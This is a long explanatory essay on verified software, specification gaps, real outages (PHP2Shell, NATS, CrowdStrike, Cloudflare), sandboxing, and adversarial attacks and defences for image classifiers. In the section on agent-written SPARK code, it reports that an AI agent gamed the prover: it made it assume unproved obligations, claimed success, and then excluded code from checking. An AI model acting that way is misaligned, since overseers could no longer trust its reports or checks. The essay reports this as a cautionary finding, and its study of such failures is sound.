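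This version of EverParse can't describe formats in which items nest to any depth, like the group bookings. Network packets rarely need such nesting, but documents and many data formats do. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON that allows it. The paper also covered CDDL, a language for describing CBOR data, and COSE, a standard for signing and encrypting it.

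The danger with nested data is that a parser may need more memory for every level, so an attacker can exhaust it. Ramananandro and colleagues avoid this for formats in which the start of each item states how many items it contains. Their validator keeps one counter of the items it still expects. It starts at 1, and for each item it subtracts 1 and adds the number of items inside. Take a group that contains Ann and a smaller group of Bob and Carl:

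| Item read | Change | Items still expected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 |
| Group of 2 | −1 + 2 | 2 |
| Ann | −1 | 1 |
| Group of 2 | −1 + 2 | 2 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 |
| Carl | −1 | 0 |

The data is complete when the counter reaches zero, and this one number is enough at any nesting depth. CBOR also allows lists that finish with an end marker instead of stating their length. Mixing both kinds would require memory that grows with the depth, so the researchers excluded lists with end markers.

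The generated code is competitive with two widely used unverified libraries. It looked up entries in a large table in less than half the time, but took about 70% longer than one library and 84% longer than the other to read through a large nested list. Ramananandro and colleagues expect to narrow some of these gaps, since they had not yet optimised the code.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a parser meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Ramananandro and colleagues found that the formal description in the COSE standard conflicted with the standard's text in two places. If they had generated a parser from that description without noticing the conflicts, the proof would have succeeded even though the parser was wrong.

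*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of a service running on several computers. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this, so the program still passed verification after researchers switched off the code that filters out repeated requests. A hotel's payment system with this fault could charge a guest twice if the browser sent the payment again. Another study, IronSpec, found ten errors in the specifications of six verified systems, each of which would have allowed an incorrect program to pass.

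The code around a verified component can also fail. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, who discovered the IronFleet problem, examined three verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, such as the routines that send packets and save files. None of the 16 was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

EverParse's guarantee is similarly limited. Swamy and colleagues list the tools it depends on, which include F*, its solver, the program that converts the result to C and the program that reads the format description. The C compiler could also introduce an error. A verified compiler would help, but its proof depends on a correct model of the processor. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. Silva and colleagues note that its model of the PowerPC processor set no limit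 on the size of a number inside an instruction, whereas the real processor has a fixed number of bits for it.

Some hardware effects don't appear in the model. A program can compute every answer correctly but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker who measures the time may learn the key. A proof that the answers are correct doesn't rule this out. Memory limits can be just as hard to include. Ramananandro and colleagues could not state in their proof system how much stack (memory for temporary data) the CBOR code uses. They argue that the amount is fixed because the code has no functions that call themselves.

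Proof is still useful despite these failures. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found bugs in every one, including in the unverified parts of CompCert. But after about six years of processor time, they had found no program that the then-current version of CompCert compiled into code that gave wrong results. Proof seems to remove nearly all the errors within its scope, and the remaining errors are in the specification, the surrounding code and the assumptions.

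### Software that AI agents write and verify

Verification used to be too expensive for most software because experts had to write the specifications and guide the proofs. AI agents now do much of this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that agents wrote in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The software includes encryption routines, a TLS client and a messaging program. The tool GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, gave high-level directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

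For most modules, the proofs show only that certain runtime errors, such as an overflow or an access outside a list, can't occur. That covers part of the no-harm standard. A few components with simple mathematics, including the widely used AES cipher, have proofs that they give the right answers. None of the network protocols has a proof that it behaves correctly or is secure.

The agent seems to save a lot of labour. A junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version of one encryption scheme, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but this is only a rough guide because it rests on a single comparison.

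Several defects remained despite the proofs. In that encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest of the standard sizes. The proofs still succeeded, and the code passed the published test cases for that size. Only the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The agent also swapped two values in the formula that SSH uses to derive its keys. The proofs didn't catch this because they covered run-time errors, and no specification stated the correct order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a standard SSH program, seemed to work because that exchange doesn't depend on the order, but OpenSSH could not read the first encrypted packet. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both might well have contained the same mistake and worked together without revealing it.

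The agent could also weaken the check. When it failed to prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume they were true, and then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and banned it. The agent then excluded parts of the code from verification. Such exclusions could not be banned automatically, because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, has to be excluded.

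A program can pass verification even when there is almost nothing to prove. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an earlier team's method to have a language model write small programs in Dafny, another language for verified software. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for one set of exercises. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any condition their results had to meet, and only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. For the rest, verification showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

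Suppose a program must find the largest number in a list. If the specification guarantees only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Vempaty and colleagues caution that their check is crude, because a program can include a meaningful guarantee without referring to a separate specification. The check also reflects the method they copied, whose sample prompt contained no such guarantees, more than it reflects what the model could do.

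Their own system does require a link to a specification. Even so, 11% of the fully verified programs in one set of Rust exercises and 15% in another failed hidden tests. The specifications may have been inadequate, but the failures could also have come from errors in the tests or in translating the programs to Rust.

Silva and colleagues measured weak specifications more directly. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. To prove that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that passes verification but gives a different answer. One exercise asks how many rungs to add to a ladder, and its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The original program answers 462 for one ladder, but a program that always answers 0 also passes.

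Of 3,910 verified Dafny programs from two public collections, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. The programs are exercises, and specifications in production software may be better. A specification can also be weak on purpose. For example, a hotel may want to give a guest any free double room, so its specification should allow several answers. A strong specification can still be wrong, because the single answer it allows may be incorrect.

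### Does the specification become the hard part?

Philipp expects the main effort to shift from writing software to specifying it as proofs become easier to produce. This had already happened for message formats without AI. EverParse generates the verified code for Hyper-V in 82 seconds, but Ramananandro reports in *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* that writing the format descriptions took about one person-year, because people had to read documents and old code and work out which messages to accept so that existing software kept working.

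In 3DGen, AI agents draft a format description from documents and existing code. The system then generates test packets to compare the new parser with the old one. But if the old parser has a bug, a new parser that matches it will have the same bug. Ramananandro therefore insists that people still have to review the description, because nobody can infer the correct format from a faulty program or incomplete documentation.

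Proofs for larger programs were still hard in 2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Most of the remaining specifications depended on facts about several parts of a project at once. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

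Vero also shows that proof attempts can expose bad specifications. Agents could submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference program violated one. These proofs revealed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. This method can't expose a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behaviour, because a program can still satisfy it.

How much of the difficulty moves from writing proofs to reviewing specifications depends on the standard of correctness. Rules such as "never read outside a list" are the same for every program, so the verifier can supply them, and making the proofs easier has almost no downside. Most of Philipp's modules benefited in this way. Proving that a program accepts exactly the valid inputs and gives the right answers requires a specification for that particular program, and I think Philipp is right that reviewing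 this specification becomes the main job.

Philipp and Ramananandro both suggest that standards bodies publish specifications that software can read. With such a specification, the swapped SSH values would have made the proof fail. This would help the hotel less, because no standard covers its rules on prices and cancellations. Its staff would have to write those rules down precisely and check them. Learned models have no such specification, so proofs about them can only give narrower guarantees.

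## Why do complex systems still fail on inputs nobody planned for?

A proof or test covers the inputs somebody listed. Large systems also depend on things their designers may not count as inputs, such as the amount of free memory, data left over from an earlier request, or a settings file that the company's own software wrote. Official reports on four failures between 2023 and 2026 describe how such inputs got past checks that work well on ordinary bad input.

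### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs on about 71% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

A PHP server handles requests one after another in long-running processes called workers. Each request has a memory limit, the same kind of defence that stops a zip bomb. When a request exceeds the limit, PHP stops it, cleans up and moves on to the next one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws. In the first, if a request reached the limit while PHP was still building some internal data, the half-built data stayed in memory. PHP later treated that data as valid and corrupted its own memory. In the second, a fatal error at the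 wrong point left PHP with the address of memory that had belonged to one request, and a later request in the same worker could use that address.

The clean-up code relied on any data it found being complete, and the code for a new request relied on nothing remaining from the last one. Neither assumption concerns the text a visitor types, so attackers could still have got in even if the hotel had validated every field and used parameterised queries throughout. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) describes one demonstration in which the attack worked before any of the site's own code had run.

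Filtering the requests was difficult too. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* points out that there is no distinctive text to match, because the attack works by making a request fail at exactly the wrong moment. The web host OVHcloud, in its *php2shell*, describes setting up a filter for signs of the attack that at first only recorded matches, because legitimate websites send some of the same things.

Ordinary tests rarely cover what happens after a request for memory fails. Suppose that handling one web request involves 10,000 requests for memory, any of which might be the first to fail. The same input can then lead to 10,001 different runs, and a normal test tries only the one in which nothing fails. SQLite's developers test for these failures in their small database, which is found in most phones, by making the first memory request fail, then the second, and so on until the operation finishes without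 a failure. This is harder for PHP because its many third-party extensions also use memory.

PHP's developers had a warning two years earlier. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month audit of PHP that the security company Quarkslab carried out in 2024, with a scope limited by the budget. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. The team suspected it could be exploited but found no concrete way to do so, and gave priority to flaws with clearer consequences.

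They worked on several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to overload servers, or requiring changes to more extensions than anyone could coordinate. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure and blames the decision process and a lack of resources. Tom's Hardware reports that the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

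On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. The fix then became the top priority and took ten weeks. The team is now moving towards majority decisions, and @IT's Japanese analysis *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) adds that the project's leaders are to step in earlier on hard cases.

The fear of shipping a bad fix was reasonable. The official fix runs to nearly 3,000 lines, according to OVHcloud. The company had to write its own fix for older versions of PHP, and its reviewers found two defects that the automated tests had missed. A month later, the PHP project fixed another 18 registered vulnerabilities in its newest version. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* notes that one of them drew comparisons with PHP2Shell. Another arises from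 an error during clean-up. So the original weakness was probably one case of a wider problem with how PHP recovers from errors.

Some specialists now think the alarm in October was excessive. Britain's NCSC had advised operators who couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attacker has to know how the target's build of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to find out remotely without crashing PHP.

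Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government, and that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix in mid-November. That share may be too high if it is based on version numbers, which a specialist at the security company Rapid7 told ITPro were unreliable. Mass break-ins do not seem to have happened, but nobody could have known that in October, and break-ins from before the fix may still come to light.

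### A flight plan with two DVLs

A valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped Britain's flight planning system on 28 August 2023. The plan complied with the international standard, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. A European system adds more waypoints before the plan reaches NATS, the company that controls air traffic over Britain. NATS's software then has to work out which part of the route lies in British airspace. For one flight, it found the entry point and searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It correctly skipped two candidates that the European system had added. The next candidate was DVL, which stood for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but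 there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it.

The programmers had assumed that the same code in both lists meant the same place, although more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The software treated the impossible route as a critical error and shut itself down to keep false data from reaching the controllers. A backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

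NATS says that six conditions had to coincide, that the software had already processed over 15 million flight plans, and that nobody could test every combination. These points are fair, but five years without a failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with an average of one failure about every 20 months.

NATS had also foreseen the problem. Its design document included a step that would have handled the duplicate, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left it out of the code. NATS had not made each step a formal requirement, so the tests checked the overall result on a large set of flight plans. A test for the missing step would have needed only one suitable plan. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel said it would have expected the two companies to check that the code followed the design, and recommended a review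 of how NATS does this.

Restarting the system didn't help because the plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the software down again each time. The error log didn't show which plan was responsible. More than four hours passed before NATS called the manufacturer, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Meanwhile, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, instead of the usual 800. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, but it caused no safety incidents. NATS first added a filter for such plans and corrected the code three weeks later.

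### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The file contained rules that help CrowdStrike's Falcon software spot suspicious activity.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, traces the crash to a miscount. The definition for this type of rule had 21 fields, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read brings down the whole machine.

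CrowdStrike validated the file before sending it, but the validator was also written for 21 values, so it found no error. This resembles a parser differential, since the validator and the program that used the file used different definitions of the format. The tests had also used a wildcard in the last field, which hid the mismatch.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the computers could no longer start normally to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. When it builds the software, the company now checks that the number of fields matches. It also added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and began to test every field with values other than wildcards and to release these files in stages.

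### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, caused its own outage on 18 November 2025. One of its programs scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The program uses a list of features (measurable properties of a request), which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network.

According to the company's post-mortem, engineers changed the access permissions on a database that morning. The query that built the list looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Until then the query had access to only one table with that name. The change also gave it access to the underlying copies, which filled the list with duplicates. The list normally held about 60 features, but it now exceeded 200, the most the scoring program had set aside memory for.

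The program was written in Rust and checked the limit correctly. But its programmer had assumed that the list would always load and had written no code to handle a failure, so the program stopped and visitors saw error pages. For a while the new permissions applied to only part of the database, so the network received good and bad files in turn and kept recovering and failing. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once Cloudflare had stopped distributing new files and restored an old one.

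Cloudflare's planned fixes included checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, adding switches to turn features off across the network, and reviewing how each part of the program handles errors.

### Trusted files, hidden state and identical backups

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each made the file that stopped their own software. Security reviewers usually look for places where an attacker could get in, so a file from the company's own database seems safe. A digital signature makes it seem safer, but proves only who sent the file and that nobody altered it on the way, not that its contents are correct. Programs can close this gap by treating every file from outside their own code as untrusted input. Checking the length of a list, for example, takes almost no time. Deciding what to do when the check fails is harder.

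PHP2Shell involved a different gap, in the specification. A program's behaviour depends on the visitor's request, whatever earlier requests left behind, and the memory available, but a specification for a web page normally mentions only the request. Validating the request can't show that the program behaves correctly for every leftover state and amount of memory. Designers can reduce the problem by starting every request from the same state. Early web servers did this by starting a new process for each request and ending it afterwards, so nothing was left over. Starting processes is slow, however, so servers now reuse worker processes.

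Backups also give less protection against software flaws than against hardware faults. Suppose a hardware fault stops each of two machines on one day in a thousand. If the machines fail independently, both will be down on only one day in a million. But if a software flaw stops one machine that often, a backup running the same software on the same inputs will stop on the same days, so both will be down on one day in a thousand. The two systems at NATS had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protect against hardware faults, but their software was identical.

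Running different software on the backup would help, but NATS told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that such software is expensive to develop, integrate and assure for safety. NATS does use different backup software for radar and radio, where a failure is more dangerous. Even separately developed programs do not fail fully independently. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran a million tests on each. More than a thousand of the tests made at least two programs fail, far more than independent errors would explain, because different programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs.

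### Containment and the Rule of Two

Designers who accept that some bad input will get through can limit the harm by restricting what each component can do, an approach called containment. The usual method is a sandbox, a process that the operating system prevents from opening files or using the network without permission. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed image decoder, for example, controls a process that can do little except decode images. Engineers now apply containment to AI agents as well.

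The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, use a simple guideline called the Rule of Two. A piece of code may have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- Its language is not memory-safe, as with C or C++.
- It runs with high privilege, outside a sandbox.

An image decoder that handles pictures from any website processes untrusted input. If it is written in C++, which is not memory-safe, it must run in a sandbox. Developers who want to run it with high privilege can rewrite it in a memory-safe language. Alternatively, a sandboxed process can convert the picture into a very simple format that the privileged code can read safely.

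The rule doesn't require anyone to predict the bad input, but following it takes more memory and slows communication between processes. When Chrome began to put each website in a separate process in 2018, Google estimated that this used 10% to 13% more memory. An attacker who controls the sandboxed process can also send malformed messages to the privileged one, so the privileged process must treat those messages as untrusted input.

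CrowdStrike's file might have passed Chromium's Rule of Two. Chromium trusts input if the program can verify that it comes from a trusted company, and Falcon's file came from CrowdStrike. Cloudflare's program was memory-safe and read Cloudflare's own file, so it would have passed easily. The rule is meant to stop attackers from taking over a computer. It offers less protection against a trusted supplier's mistake or a program that stops running.

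CrowdStrike could have contained the failure by running less of Falcon in the kernel, so that an error stopped Falcon but left Windows running. Security companies use the kernel because it lets them see malicious programs early and makes their own software hard to switch off. In November 2024 Microsoft announced that it would develop ways for security products to work outside the kernel.

Operators of PHP systems could limit some of the damage with ordinary precautions. ITPro reports that the confirmed break-ins mainly involved firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and restricting access to those pages takes little effort. Shared web hosting is harder to protect. OVHcloud, for example, runs more than 6 million websites on about 5,000 servers. Giving each site its own machine would protect it from the others but remove the saving that makes shared hosting cheap.

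### Releasing changes in stages

Another way to limit the damage is to send a change to a few machines first and wait. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost immediately. If the company had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent rule files everywhere at the same time to protect customers from new attacks quickly.

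That delay is the main drawback. Cloudflare updated its bot list so often for a similar reason, because bots change their behaviour to avoid detection. Speed contributed to another outage on 5 December 2025, when a settings change that went to the entire network within seconds exposed an old bug and disrupted about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers had made the change while protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in other software.

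Waiting to patch the PHP2Shell flaws was dangerous. Fastly recorded attack tools named after them more than nine hours before the fixes came out. OVHcloud still installed its new versions on test servers first and then rolled them out gradually, because a faulty fix could have broken millions of websites at once.

Staged release works best for a change that fails quickly on most machines, but does almost nothing to catch an input that turns up once in 15 million flight plans. The flawed software at NATS had been in daily use for five years, so no realistic trial period would have revealed the flaw.

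### Stopping or carrying on

When a program detects an error it didn't expect, it can stop or carry on without the faulty part. Stopping avoids wrong results but interrupts the service, so the better choice depends on whether wrong results or an interruption would do more harm.

NATS chose to stop because controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart. It told the panel that the software could not determine whether only one plan was faulty, so skipping it and continuing might have been unsafe. The manufacturer added that the system must never lose a message, because later messages update earlier ones and make no sense without them.

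These are good reasons for not discarding the plan, but they don't require every other flight to wait for it. The system could have set the plan aside after the first failure, along with any later messages about the same flight, and alerted a person. To guard against a wider fault, it could have shut down fully if a second or third plan failed soon afterwards. This would have required changes to how the queue and the processing software communicate, since the queue removed a plan only after successful processing. The manufacturer conceded that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup after it stopped the main system.

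Cloudflare's outage showed the effects of both choices, because the company was still moving customers from an older version of its traffic-handling software to a newer one. The newer version stopped with an error. The older one carried on but gave every request a bot score of zero. Real scores run from 1 for an obvious bot to 99 for an obvious human, so zero meant only that the software had not computed a score. Websites that blocked requests with low scores therefore turned away real people, while websites that didn't use the score were unaffected. Carrying on was better for most customers here because the bot score is only an extra, but carrying on without a component that checks passwords would have let anyone in.

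A program can also return to the last version of the data that worked, as Cloudflare's engineers eventually did by hand. An hour-old bot list is still useful, but flight data goes out of date faster. NATS stored data for the next four hours of flights, but aircraft changed their routes and speeds, and staff had to restrict traffic after little more than two hours.

For its older PHP versions, OVHcloud decided to immediately end any worker that runs out of memory and replace it with a fresh one. This removes the half-built data along with everything else in the worker, but it also prevents the website's own clean-up code from running. If the hotel's program had marked a room as taken while a guest was paying, the room might stay blocked until somebody noticed. Attackers can also slow the website by making one worker after another stop, although that is usually better than letting them control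 it.

Stopping causes smaller losses when people can take over the work. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the system's capacity by hand would need about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. Even if this manual backup had prevented all the losses from the 2023 failure, it would have paid for itself only if such a failure happened every seven to nine years. The panel accepted NATS's view that the expense was not justified, partly because so much typing would introduce new errors.

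## Can the inputs to a learned model be checked or cleaned?

After each of those failures, engineers could write a rule that would have caught the bad input, such as a check that a list has at most 200 entries. They usually can't do this for a learned model, such as the one that reads handwritten dates from the hotel's scanned booking forms. A program can check that a scan is a proper image file of the right size and that every brightness value lies between 0 and 255. But images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, and about 10^1888 different images of that size would pass such a check. Nearly all of them look like static, and no grammar defines which of the rest show a 7, just as none defines which images from a car's camera show a stop sign.

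A checker that could always tell whether a label is right for an image would have to solve the model's own task. With such a checker, the hotel could read any digit without the model, by trying all ten labels and keeping the one the checker accepts. In practice, a checker for images is usually another learned model that makes its own mistakes.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a learned model gets it wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that an attacker can usually find such an alteration for any image that a modern classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) labels correctly.

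Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output when an attacker chooses them. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. If random noise moves every number up or down by 8 of the 255 brightness levels, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 4. An attacker who knows the weights can make equally faint changes that all push the total the same way, moving it by 246. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can still calculate whether raising or lowering each number pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A model's performance on random noise is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker can do.

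To measure robustness, researchers look for the worst result near each image. Let f be the model, x an image, y its right label and d(x, x′) the distance between two images. The loss is a number for how wrong an answer is, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst loss within distance ε is

max of loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

A model's robust error is its average error on ordinary images when an attacker makes the most damaging allowed alteration to each one. This is a stricter measure than the average failure rate, but less strict than requiring an ordinary program to handle every input, because the attacker chooses the alteration but not the original image.

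The distance ε substitutes for the missing specification. Nobody can define all images of a 7, but people can agree that a 7 is still a 7 after every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. Two measures of distance are common. One is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a limit of 8/255 allows every number to move by up to 8 levels. The other is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Even small limits leave far too many images to search. With a limit of 8 levels, a CIFAR-10 image can have about 10^3780 altered versions.

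### Cleaning the image first

Early defences altered the image to remove the attacker's changes before it reached the model. In 2018 Chuan Guo and colleagues tried compressing images, because compression discards faint detail. The same year Weilin Xu and colleagues published feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours or blurs the image slightly. If the model's answer changes a lot after squeezing, the program treats the image as an attack.

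Later defences used generative models, which produce new images. A diffusion model, for example, generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. To purify an image, a program adds some noise to it, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too.

These defences did well in their first tests but much worse in later ones. An attacker can treat the cleaning step and the classifier as one larger model and look for changes that survive both, but many early tests used attacks that ignored the cleaning. Diffusion models are especially hard to test because they are slow and involve randomness, so a defence can look strong only because the attack was weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found the benefits of diffusion-based defences overstated. One estimated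 robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, at about 46%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the attacker's changes.

Cleaning an image attempts to canonicalise it, but scans, unlike dates, have no rule for determining which ones mean the same thing, and the model itself is meant to determine that.

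### Rejecting suspicious images

A less ambitious defence is to reject suspicious images and have a clerk at the hotel read those forms instead. Many researchers expected this to be easier than classifying altered images correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and found that the properties these methods relied on were not inherent in adversarial examples. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use.

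There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is much easier than robust classification. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. The detector is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector at distance ε could build an equally robust classifier at distance ε/2.

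The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives that one.

Suppose an attacker has changed x into z, which is at most ε/2 away, and the detector rejects z. The search must succeed, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, where the detector either rejects an image or gives it the right label. It accepted this image, so the label is right. If the detector accepts z in the first step, the label is right for the same reason.

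Nobody could run this classifier, because for a detector that is robust to changes of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, the second step would have to search up to 10^2931 images. But the theorem is still a useful test of whether a published result is plausible, because the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to growing evidence that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computing time does. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8 levels implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 levels, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers mentioned this. Researchers later broke many of those detectors completely.

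The theorem does not rule out a good, fast detector. If someone finds a way to gain robustness by using more computing time, the classifier that a strong detector implies will no longer be implausible. A detector could also be useful because it handles changes twice as large as that classifier does. But the best detectors with proven robustness perform almost exactly as the theorem would predict from the best classifiers with proven robustness, so rejecting inputs seems unlikely to be an easy solution.

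### Training on attacks

The most successful practical defence changes the model and leaves the input alone. In adversarial training, the computer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images:

```
repeat:
    take some training images with their labels
    for each image:
        search within distance ε for the change that raises the loss most
    adjust the model to lower its loss on the changed images
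```

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a loop of this kind. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the worst loss for each image, averaged over all the images. The worst loss is only approximated, because finding the true maximum would mean solving a very hard problem for every image, so a better attack may still find a change that training missed.

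This makes it important to test defences with strong attacks. The public ranking *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers tested more than 50 published defences and found that the robust accuracy reported for most of them was over ten percentage points too high. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the ranked models with ordinary models without such defences. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

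| Images | Largest change to any number | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded on about a fifth of the images that the model had classified correctly. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so there may be a better model that it doesn't include.

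Making a model robust also reduces its accuracy. The gap between the last two columns is partly due to the ordinary models' better designs. But when Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the robust ones were still less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the ranking. About half of these comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. For the hotel, that could mean misreading several more forms in every hundred, including those from honest guests.

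All these scores assume a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. In the table, the attacker may change every number slightly but may not rotate the picture or put a sticker on it. A study that *Auto-ART* cites tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When one success by any attack counted as a failure, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a harsh test, but a real attacker can also choose the method.

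### Randomised smoothing

A good score against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

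Suppose the classifier returns class A for a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up, class B, for a share pB. If an attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by r. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shares can't change much.

To find out how much they can change, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that the shift would hurt most. They prove that this is one that separates A from everything else with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Only the distance to that boundary then matters. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For a share pA of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from the original image. The shift brings the image closer to the boundary by r, so A's share is now at least

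Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

Solving for r shows that the answer can't change if r is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

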